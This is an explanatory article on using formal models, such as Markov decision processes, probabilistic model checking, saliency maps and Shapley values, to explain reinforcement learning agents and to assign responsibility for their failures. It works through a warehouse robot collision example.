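# Formal behavioural models for explaining reinforcement learning agents and assigning responsibility for their failures

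## The questions asked after a failure and the models used to answer them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Nobody writes down what the agent should do in each situation. Instead, it learns a rule for choosing actions, called its policy. The policy is usually stored in a neural network, and engineers cannot read the reasons for its actions from the network's weights. These agents have beaten professional poker players and outplayed people at Go and chess, and researchers now want to use them for driving, energy systems and bridge maintenance.

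When a reinforcement learning agent does harm, people want to know what happened and who is accountable. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for what a system did and to bear the consequences. Formal behavioural models can help meet that duty. They are explicit models of the environment, the agent or both, which an investigator can use to answer questions by calculation or proof. They take more work to build than the more familiar saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, and their answers are valid only to the extent that the model matches the real environment and agent.

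Bekkemoen (2023) reviewed 189 studies in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*. Saulières (2025) covered more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreement on how to classify them. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. This is a sensible way to sort explanations, but an inquiry after an accident needs more than explanations.

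### Five questions

Suppose a robot carrying goods through a warehouse hits a worker. The question "Whose fault was it?" combines at least five questions that require different evidence.

The question of why the robot did what it did concerns a decision, for example the decision to hold its speed as it came down the aisle. A good answer names the features of the situation that mattered and compares the action with an alternative, such as braking.

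After a collision, an investigator may ask which of the robot's actions caused it. A robot makes thousands of choices in a shift, and most of them have nothing to do with the accident. To find the ones that do, the investigator has to work out what would have happened in the same run if the robot had acted differently. One tool for this is the structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and a noise term. The investigator can use it to replay a run with one change.

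One question after a failure is how much each party contributed. The worker may have stepped out from behind a shelf, and a second robot may have blocked the wider aisle. A failure can have several causes, and listing them does not show how much each contributed.

One question after a collision is whether the robot acted in order to cause it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that accountability requires distinguishing intended outcomes from negligent designs and true accidents. They think it plausible that a manufacturer whose agent harms people intentionally should face a higher standard than one whose agent does so by negligence or bad luck. By "intention" they mean the state of the world towards which the agent plans, and they make no claim about consciousness.

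Who must answer for the failure? This question is about people and organisations, while the other four are about the run and the robot. The answer depends on law, contracts and who was in a position to prevent the harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the same method, treats evidence of intentional behaviour as a necessary step in an accountability process, but leaves who is responsible and who pays outside its scope.

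### States, actions and policies

To calculate anything, an investigator needs a model of the situation, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a state as one way the world can be, so any information the agent could use to decide belongs in the state.

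The Markov assumption is a strong one, that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a robot's brakes fade as they heat up, a model whose states contain only position and speed breaks this assumption, because two robots in the same place at the same speed will stop differently depending on how often each has braked. Adding brake temperature to the state fixes this but makes the model bigger.

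For training, the MDP also needs a reward function. The training algorithm looks for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less. An investigator asking about a crash does not need the reward and can instead mark some states as crashes and ask how likely a run is to enter one.

A policy determines how the agent chooses an action in each state. The simplest kind keeps no memory of the past and always chooses the same action in the same state. Some others choose at random among several actions, with fixed probabilities. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

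An MDP has a crash probability only once the policy is fixed, because the MDP alone leaves open what the agent will do. If the policy always takes action π(s) in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy randomises, the probability is the average of P(s, a, s′) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one in s. The result is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but no choices to make. The probability of any finite trace is then the product of the probabilities of its steps.

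### The warehouse robot

The following model uses invented figures and is small enough to check by hand. The robot approaches a worker and decides twice, once while it is far away and once when it is near, whether to keep its speed or brake. A run ends in either "crash" or "clear", where "clear" means the robot has passed without touching anyone.

| State | Action | What follows | Trained policy |
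|---|---|---|---|
| far | keep | near-fast (1.0) | takes this action |
| far | brake | near-slow (0.9) or near-fast (0.1) | |
| near-fast | keep | crash (0.5) or clear (0.5) | |
| near-fast | brake | crash (0.2) or clear (0.8) | takes this action |
| near-slow | keep | crash (0.1) or clear (0.9) | takes this action |
| near-slow | brake | clear (1.0) | |

The second row gives a probability of 0.1 that the robot brakes early and still arrives fast, to allow for a slippery floor or a late response.

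The accident log records the states far, near-fast and crash, with the actions "keep" at far and "brake" at near-fast. Under the trained policy, that trace has probability 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2. The actions matter as much as the states, because a robot that braked at far and skidded would have passed through the same three states, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the inquiry would be quite different.

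### Computing the chance of a crash

The reach probability of a set of states is the probability that a run ever enters it. Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates such probabilities, and more complex ones, on an explicit model. The investigator states the property to be checked in a formal language. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of requiring that the agent not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

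The trained policy brakes in near-fast, so the crash probability from there is 0.2. In near-slow it keeps its speed, so the probability is 0.1. In far it keeps its speed and is certain to reach near-fast, so the probability is also 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is bad depends on what else the robot could have done. So the investigator also wants the highest and lowest crash probability that any policy could produce. With two actions in each of three states there are only eight simple policies here, and one could list them all. But the number doubles with every further state, and a model with forty such states has about a trillion policies. Working backwards avoids the list. Give crash the value 1 and clear the value 0. Then fill in each earlier state from the states that can follow it:

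Pmax(s) = the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) × Pmax(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the minimum, replace "largest" with "smallest".

The two actions give 0.5 and 0.2 at near-fast, and 0.1 and 0 at near-slow, so these are the maximum and minimum at each state. At far, keeping speed always leads to near-fast, so it gives at most 0.5 and at least 0.2. Braking at far gives at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 and at least 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The maximum at far is therefore 0.5, from keeping speed, and the minimum is 0.02, from braking.

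| State | Maximum | Minimum | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| near-fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| near-slow | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The five questions already have different answers in this example. Braking at near-fast was the robot's last action before it hit the worker, and it was also the best action available there. Keeping speed at far did not itself cause a collision, but it ruled out a crash probability of 0.02. The policy also has a fault that could never appear in the log. At near-slow it would keep its speed and accept a 0.1 chance of a crash, although braking would remove the risk, but it never reaches near-slow because it never brakes at far. Correcting only the decision at far would therefore reduce the crash probability to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and reaching 0.02 requires correcting both decisions.

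The minimum also depends on the modeller's guess about the floor. As Cano Córdoba puts it, guarantees of this kind are only as good as the model. If early braking failed half the time instead of one time in ten, the minimum from far would be 0.1. If it always failed, the minimum would be 0.2 and the trained policy would have done as well as any policy could. The log of a single run is not enough to determine which failure rate is right.

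To find the maximum or minimum reach probability, it is enough to consider policies that neither randomise nor use memory. A policy that randomises gets a weighted average of what its actions would give, and an average cannot exceed its largest term or fall below its smallest. Memory does not help because, in an MDP, the past has no bearing on the future once the present state is known. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats this as a classical result. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) explains that the best policy for more complicated properties, such as visiting two places in a given order, may need a finite amount of memory.

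The warehouse model has no loops, so one backward sweep solves it, but most real models have loops. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a small grid tries to move east and succeeds with probability 0.6; otherwise it stays where it is. If it keeps trying, the chance that it has moved is 0.6 after one attempt, 0.84 after two and 0.936 after three, approaching 1 without reaching it. Value iteration, the method that model-checking tools use most, similarly repeats the backward step over all states until the values hardly change. If the property has a deadline of 30 steps, 30 repetitions give the exact answer.

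Without a deadline, one must decide when to stop value iteration. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration can need exponentially many repetitions in the worst case, though it often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common benchmarks. Linear programming is an exact alternative. To find the maximum probability of a crash, it fixes the value of a crash at 1 and finds the smallest state values such that no action's weighted average of next-state values exceeds the value of the state where it is taken. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but that size multiplies with every variable in the state.

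### The same calculation on a trained network

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) did this calculation for a neural-network policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget, which refills every four years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9. Each year the agent chooses, for each bridge, whether to do nothing, perform minor or major maintenance, or replace it. With four hidden layers of 512 units, the network has far too many weights for a person to read.

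COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that the policy induces. It starts from the initial state, queries the network for its action, adds every possible next state and its probability, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. When used to check whether any bridge ever fails, it produced a chain of 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full MDP. The whole check took 51 seconds on an ordinary processor and gave a failure probability of 3.55 per cent.

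Gross describes this as slightly above the theoretical minimum of zero, which seems generous. An inquiry would dwell on a chance of about 1 in 28 that a bridge fails when some other policy would have had none. The absolute figures mean little, as Gross says, because the deterioration rates are artificial. The saving in size applies only to computing the policy's own probability. To learn that the minimum was zero, Gross had to check the full MDP, since a minimum over all policies involves states that the trained one never visits. The comparison with other possible policies therefore takes the most computation, and it is also what an investigator most needs. The tool requires policies without memory and a model with discrete states and actions, which excludes many real robots unless someone first builds a simplified model of them.

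Much of the software for verifying neural networks performs a less demanding check, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls step-wise verification. The checker takes a region of inputs around one situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead with some sensor noise, and tries to prove that the network never selects the unsafe action in that region. It needs no model of the environment, and the tools for it are the most mature in the field. The warehouse robot's policy would pass a step-wise check that it brakes at near-fast. Its mistake came one decision earlier, when neither action could cause an immediate collision. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be sound at every step and still fail over a long run as errors compound. Multi-step verification covers whole runs and can catch this, but it has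 to include the environment's dynamics and scales much less well.

### Agents that store their intentions

Some of the five questions used to be easier to answer. From the 1980s and 1990s onwards, some AI researchers built agents around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI agents). Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, tried to bring the theory of these agents together with working implementations. The formal logics proved too complex for practical theorem-proving, and Rao (1996) observed that the systems people actually built tended to hold the three attitudes as data structures. An investigator can print out these data structures to see what the agent believed, desired and intended.

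*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the reasoning cycle of these agents. A belief revision function updates the agent's beliefs with new observations and keeps them consistent. An option-generation function then produces desires from the updated beliefs and current intentions. A filter drops unrealistic or unachievable desires, and the rest become intentions, which the agent pursues by selecting a plan.

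*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose intentions can be used to explain its actions. Each plan in the robot's library has a trigger, a condition on the robot's beliefs and a list of steps, which can include smaller intentions. When an event matches the trigger and the beliefs satisfy the condition, the robot adopts the plan as an intention. In one example, a user asks the robot to clear the cups from the table, and it goes to the dishwasher first. To explain this, a program follows the chain of active intentions upwards and collects the conditions attached to them. The explanation is that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full.

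If the warehouse robot had worked this way, the investigator could look up in its code whether "reach the worker" was among its intentions and whether it believed the aisle was empty. This would settle what the robot was aiming to do, but not always who was at fault. The belief might be false because of a dirty sensor, and the fault would then lie with whoever was supposed to clean it. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that intentions are not explicitly present in trained agents. The warehouse robot's network takes in "far" and puts out "keep", and no entry in it corresponds to a goal or a belief about the aisle.

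The investigator can still compare the agent's behaviour with the behaviour that was possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do this with an intention quotient, which places the agent's own probability of an outcome on a scale from the lowest that any allowed policy could produce (0) to the highest (1). They claim only to find evidence of intention, partly because the agent's beliefs remain unknown. A policy can steer towards a collision because collisions were highly rewarded in training or because its sensors never registered the worker, and the two cases can look the same in the model.

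## What saliency maps show and what they leave out

An investigator can make a saliency map from just the trained network and the input it received, without modelling the environment. Researchers have often used these maps on agents that play Atari games. Such an agent's network takes the pixels of the last few screens and computes a score for each possible action. The map is a coloured overlay on the screen.

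### Four ways to make a map

Ziyu Wang and colleagues (2016) computed the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which an output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is quick because one backward pass through the network covers all the pixels for a given output, but it describes only the effects of very small changes to the pixels.

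Greydanus and colleagues (2018) made perturbation maps by blurring a small patch of the screen, running the network again and recording how much its outputs changed. They repeated this across the screen, and drew one map for the policy and another for the value function, the network's estimate of future reward. Saulières explains that they blurred the screen once per group of five pixels to save computation.

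Iyer and colleagues (2018) measured the saliency of whole objects. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over one object in the background colour, and measures the change in the Q-values, the network's estimates of the return from each action.

Attention maps display weights from inside the agent. Mott and colleagues (2019) used a network that gives each region of the screen a weight, which controls how much of that region's information reaches the later layers. Developers have to build this mechanism into the agent before training, so the method does not help with an ordinary network that has already caused an accident.

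### Claims that nobody had tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) made the founding critique in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 90 papers citing one of these four methods and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty claims also explained the behaviour, and only three had further experimental support. For one of those three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training.

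Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would disprove this. To avoid this problem, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims: some concept is salient, so the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this form. One concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. A popular account holds that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and a bright patch on the tunnel in a saliency map seems to confirm it. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. If the agent had learned about tunnels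 in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The bright patch was therefore poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels, though the agent may still have aimed at some, since the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

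The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, while saliency on the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of which changes to it would reduce the reward.

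People watching the maps also thought that enemies looked brighter when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and mixed, from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039, so the pattern people saw was not real.

### Changing pixels and changing the game

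Most saliency methods alter the image given to the network without changing the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. For example, blurring part of a Breakout screen moves no bricks but produces an image that the game could never draw. The network's response to such an image may not be a good guide to how it behaves in real play.

When an experimenter shifts the bricks in ToyBox, the game draws a proper screen from the changed state. Atrey and colleagues call this a semantics-preserving change because the concept in question, a tunnel, survives. However, moving the player to test one idea may alter other things that matter, which makes the result hard to interpret.

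The difference matters because people want explanations in terms of things such as tunnels and enemies. Many arrangements of pixels can show the same tunnel, and pixels can change without changing anything a person would name.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and cannot explain behaviour by themselves. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this use in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up saliency over each object on the screen to get a profile of each agent, showing the share that went to the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They tracked these profiles through training for four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN.

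In Breakout, the bricks ended with about 60 per cent of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. Three other saliency methods also showed this difference. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the ordinary game, so its score did not reveal the weakness.

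This is good evidence that a map can point to a real weakness, though the recolouring established it. The method also has limits that would matter in a warehouse. Someone has to label the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues warn that labelling may hide relations such as distance and velocity, which mostly determine whether a robot should brake.

### Tests of faithfulness

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether an attribution reports what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. Researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. The common deletion test removes the parts of the input that a method ranks highest and measures how far performance drops. The insertion test keeps only those parts and measures how much performance recovers.

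Both tests need something to replace the missing parts, such as grey, blur or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, for supervised learning in general, that the ranking of methods depends heavily on which replacement is used.

A perturbation map measures how changing an input affects an agent's next action, but it leaves out how that action changes later states and, through them, later actions. Kim and Park (2026) measured these later effects in *IMPACT-VLA*. They studied a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using two camera views, the arm's own position readings and a written instruction. The policy was trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but its early actions also affect its later ones. They divided each of 30 tasks into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase, and re-ran the whole task to see whether the policy still succeeded.

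Kim and Park compared the ranking they got by re-running the task with one based only on how much the immediate action changed. On the deletion test, re-running the task scored 0.810 and the immediate-action ranking scored 0.670, against 0.278 for a random order. On the insertion test, they scored 0.104 and 0.030 respectively, so neither method was good at finding a small set of inputs that would suffice. Kim and Park also tried four kinds of replacement, and the rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.734 and 0.816.

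Kim and Park's method needs 2,688 runs for one kind of replacement on a task with five phases and four kinds of input. Such a task has 20 blocks to restore. The method samples 128 random orders in which to restore them, and each order takes 21 runs. Kim and Park also started only from successful runs and leave failures to future work, whereas an accident investigator would have to start from a failure.

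### Separating behaviour, outcomes and predictions

"Important" can mean several things. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate a feature's influence on what the agent does (behaviour), on the return it then gets (outcome) and on an estimate of that return (prediction). Their method, SVERL, uses the Shapley value, which divides a total among parties by each one's average marginal contribution. Here the parties are the n features of a state, and feature i receives

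φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of the other features, and |C| is the number of features in C. The function v(C) gives the result when only the features in C are known. For behaviour, v is the probability of the action. For outcomes, it is the expected return if the agent knows only the features in C in this state and acts normally everywhere else. For predictions, it is the estimated return.

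One example is a car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The car turns right, although the route to the left is just as short. At the second junction, the sign points left and gives the distance as 2 miles. The car turns left, since a right turn would take it off the map. Each turn has a reward of −1 and arriving has a reward of 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

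| Share for each feature (direction and distance alike) | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without the sign, the car would turn either way with probability 0.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction and raises the probability of the turn taken to 1, so the two features share the gain of 0.5. At the first junction, this change in probability doesn't affect the return. At the second, a car without the sign would get 9 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 4, so the two features share the gain of 5. The predicted return without any information is 8.5. The sign lowers it to 8 at the first junction and raises it to 9 at the second.

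Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier researchers computed Shapley values for the value function. These values explain the function's predictions, and reading them as explanations of the agent's behaviour can be very misleading. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so no square helps predict the result and every Shapley value for prediction is zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the Shapley values for outcome are highest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent has to block. A perturbation map of the value function can be misread in the same way.

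SVERL still depends on an assumption about what the agent would do if it could not see a feature. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy over the visited states that match the known features. Distance then gets credit in the road-sign example even if the car's program never reads it, because distance and direction are correlated. The alternative is to fill in the missing features independently, which gives an unused feature zero credit but may query the policy about states that cannot exist. The two choices could lead an inquiry into a faulty sensor to different conclusions.

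Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, since the number of feature sets doubles with each feature. A four-by-four game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is near the limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate the values instead. The error was small in a code-breaking game with 53 states, where they could calculate the true values. Training also converged on a version with at least 280 billion states, but they could not check the accuracy there. They have not yet run user studies.

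Shapley values don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning either, as Beechey and colleagues acknowledge. In a 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi game and published an interpretation of the swapped figures. They now recommend treating interpretations of Shapley values as hypotheses to check, much as Atrey and colleagues do for saliency maps.

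### What a fuller answer requires

Suppose the investigator of the warehouse accident makes a perturbation map of the camera frame at "far", where the robot kept its speed, and the map highlights the worker at the end of the aisle.

An explanation needs a foil, which is the "that" in "why this rather than that?" Here the foil is braking. The map shows that blurring the worker changed the network's outputs, but not whether the worker's presence favoured keeping speed or braking. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes a specified foil and makes a small change to a game screen so that the agent chooses that action instead. In one Space Invaders screen, removing an enemy changes the action from moving left and shooting to moving right. Of the five things missing from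 the heatmap, the foil is probably the easiest to supply, since one could also map the difference between the scores for "keep" and "brake".

The investigator also needs a model of what the actions lead to. How much the robot lost by keeping its speed at "far" depends on how often early braking fails on that floor. The heatmap depends only on the network and the frame, so it would be the same whatever the failure rate.

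A saliency map also leaves out situations that the robot did not meet. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that explanations should let people infer how likely an agent is to act in a certain way in given circumstances, so that they can judge when to trust it and when to take control. The map of "far" does not show that the robot's policy would also fail to brake at "near-slow".

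The investigator needs a claim that a test could refute. The saliency map fits both "the robot saw the worker and ignored him" and "the robot mistook him for a shelf". A better claim would be that the robot brakes for a person only within, say, five metres, because the investigator could check this by moving a simulated worker closer step by step.

The investigator also needs a list of the parties involved. The heatmap can only colour what is in the frame, so it leaves out the second robot that blocked the wider aisle, whoever was responsible for the floor, and the engineers who chose the reward.

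## Building and checking a model of the environment

The warehouse model has three states in which the robot acts, and its probabilities are invented. After a real accident, someone has to choose the states and measure the probabilities, and both steps can change how badly the robot seems to have behaved.

### States, actions and other actors

A variable missing from the state can make a sensible action look like a mistake. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a taxi that drives away from its passenger, which puzzles an observer who doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel. Their program searches for the missing fact by changing the model and retraining the agent. If the taxi can drive through walls, it still goes the wrong way, but if it no longer needs fuel, it heads straight for the passenger. The program can work without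 exact transition probabilities, but it tests only the changes that someone has listed.

Dividing each variable more finely makes the model more accurate but also larger. Cano Córdoba modelled two cars approaching a crossing, each with a distance from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2 and a speed from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. This gives 51 × 51 × 21 × 21, or about 1.15 million, states. Distance steps of 1 metre would give about 4.5 million. No run broke the safety rule, but the controller occasionally reached a state for which the model contained no safe action, which Cano Córdoba attributed to rounding.

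He also modelled a self-parking car among pedestrians. The actions were settings of the brake and throttle pedals, and he left out steering because braking was enough to prevent collisions. That suits a safety system, but an investigator can't use the model to determine whether the car could have steered around someone.

A model can treat other people as opponents or as random processes. At the crossing, the safety system accounted for the worst move a pedestrian could make, up to 1 metre in any direction every half second. In the car park, pedestrians moved at random, with no tendency to keep going the same way, and an adult averaged about 2.8 metres per second, a jogging pace. If the model assumes that the warehouse worker always makes the worst possible move, even the best policy will crash more often, and the trained robot will look better by comparison.

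### Writing a model by hand or from a simulator

For the crossing, Cano Córdoba wrote the rules for the car's motion by hand. The car accelerates or brakes at 2 metres per second squared, or coasts, and elementary physics gives its next position. Anyone can check such rules by reading them. However, he had to choose cautious rules, which need tuning for each application.

For the car park, he used a digital twin, a detailed simulator of a vehicle called the Simrod. He ran 100 short simulations for each combination of 11 speeds and 7 pedal settings, 7,700 in all. The frequency of each change in speed became its probability in the MDP. An event with a true probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs, in which case its probability in the MDP is zero. This matters for accidents, which often involve rare events.

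Cano Córdoba checked two assumptions behind this model: that the change in speed depends mainly on the pedal, and that the distance covered depends mainly on the speed. He reported very high correlations for both, except when cars were already moving so slowly that they stopped before the brakes had their full effect. The check used the same kind of simulated data as the model, with no measurements from a physical car. It therefore shows that the MDP has a suitable form for imitating the simulator, but not that the simulator matches real driving.

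He also tested the model by using the MDP to compute a shield, a program that overrides unsafe commands, and comparing it with an automatic emergency brake in 20 simulated arrangements of pedestrians. The average distance to the nearest pedestrian was similar, 4.07 metres with the shield and 4.20 with the emergency brake. The shield gave a smoother ride, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 0.65 against 1.00 metres per second cubed, though results varied widely between runs. This is only weak evidence that the probabilities are right, since braking hard at parking speeds is usually safe and a shield based on a worse model might have done as well.

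### Learning a model from logs

Automata learning infers an MDP, including its states, from recorded runs. Passive methods use existing runs, while active methods choose new ones. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) compares an active method with IoAlergia, a leading passive algorithm.

IoAlergia first arranges the runs in a tree. Runs that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge, and the algorithm counts how many runs take each branch. It then merges points in the tree into one state if they have the same observation and statistically similar futures. Finally, it turns the counts into probabilities.

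In the warehouse, the robot can reach near-fast by keeping its speed or by braking and skidding. If the floor is slippery, late braking may fail more often after a skid. With enough runs, IoAlergia would split near-fast into two states, even though the data does not record the floor's condition. But if the robot crashed in 20 of 100 runs after keeping its speed and in 4 of 10 after a skid, the difference could easily be chance, and the algorithm would probably merge the two cases into one state.

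Tappler and colleagues' active method treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same observation and every later sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of future observations. It runs tests to look for differences between histories and to check each draft model. In their experiments, it was more accurate than IoAlergia with about the same amount of data. With unlimited data, it converges to the correct model.

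An investigator with a fixed log cannot run new tests. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out this limitation for active learning in general. It also describes a research agenda that still lists finite-data guarantees for probabilistic models as an open challenge.

Both methods need a limited set of distinct observations, but a robot's sensors almost never give the same reading twice. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called CASTLE that deals with this by reducing the number of variables, grouping similar readings into clusters and running IoAlergia on the clusters. CASTLE then computes a policy from the learned model, tries it in the environment and adds the new runs to the data.

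CASTLE began with 2,500 runs of a trained agent for each of four standard control tasks. Each task's runs contained between 210,000 and 560,000 readings, and the final models had between 213 and 1,122 states. In a spacecraft-landing game, a policy computed from the model landed 81 per cent of the time when people had chosen how to reduce the variables, but only 35 per cent when an automatic method did so. In most of the failures, the spacecraft hovered near the pad without crashing. So people still had to do some of the modelling, at least for this game.

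The trained warehouse robot never brakes at far, so its log contains no evidence of how often early braking works. That figure would have to come from earlier training runs, in which the robot still tried different actions, or from new trials.

### How much the error matters

Suppose an engineer tests the robot's late braking against a dummy. If the crash probability is about 0.2, the number of trials needed to estimate it to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence is

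n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 62

Estimating the probability to within 0.05 takes about 246 trials, since halving the error quadruples the number of trials needed. The formula relies on an approximation and a guess at the probability. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither, but it requires 185 trials to get within 0.1.

Because the trained policy always arrives at near-fast, an error in this one number passes straight through to its crash probability from far.

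| Crash probability when braking at near-fast | Trained policy, from far | Best policy, from far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.035 |

If the true value is 0.35, the robot is far more dangerous than the model predicts, and the change also affects any judgement of intent. But in every row the trained policy is ten times as likely to crash as the best one, so the finding that the robot should have braked earlier still holds. The value 0.35 also lies outside the range from 0.1 to 0.3 that the 62 trials were meant to establish. This could be bad luck, or it could be because the engineer tested on a dry floor and the accident happened on a wet one, in which case more trials on the dry floor would not help.

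### Models with probability intervals

An interval MDP gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. Analysts then usually calculate the worst case, as though an opponent chose the least favourable value within each interval.

Suppose late braking crashes with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, early braking fails with probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and the other figures stay the same. The trained policy's crash probability from far is then between 0.1 and 0.3, while that of a policy that always brakes is between 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Even the highest crash probability for always braking is below the lowest for the trained policy, so an inquiry could conclude that a safer policy existed without settling the exact figures.

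*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) explains how to get such intervals from counts. It treats each observed transition as an independent trial and calculates an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The chances of error add up, so each interval needs a higher confidence than the model as a whole. The warehouse has four actions with uncertain outcomes, so 95 per cent confidence in the whole model requires 98.75 per cent for each action. This raises the number of braking trials needed from 62 to about 100. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) says that policies computed from such models have a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that the result is close to right with a stated confidence.

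Intervals can also be too cautious. A wet floor would make both early and late braking less reliable, but separate intervals for the two allow a model in which the floor is wet for one and dry for the other. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) links such transitions through shared parameters and gets much tighter estimates. In this example, the slipperiness of the floor could be one of those parameters.

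If the interval for an event's probability includes zero, the event may or may not be possible. For example, if early braking works in all 30 trials, its failure rate could still be nearly 0.1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that intervals that include zero make it harder to verify complex properties of long runs.

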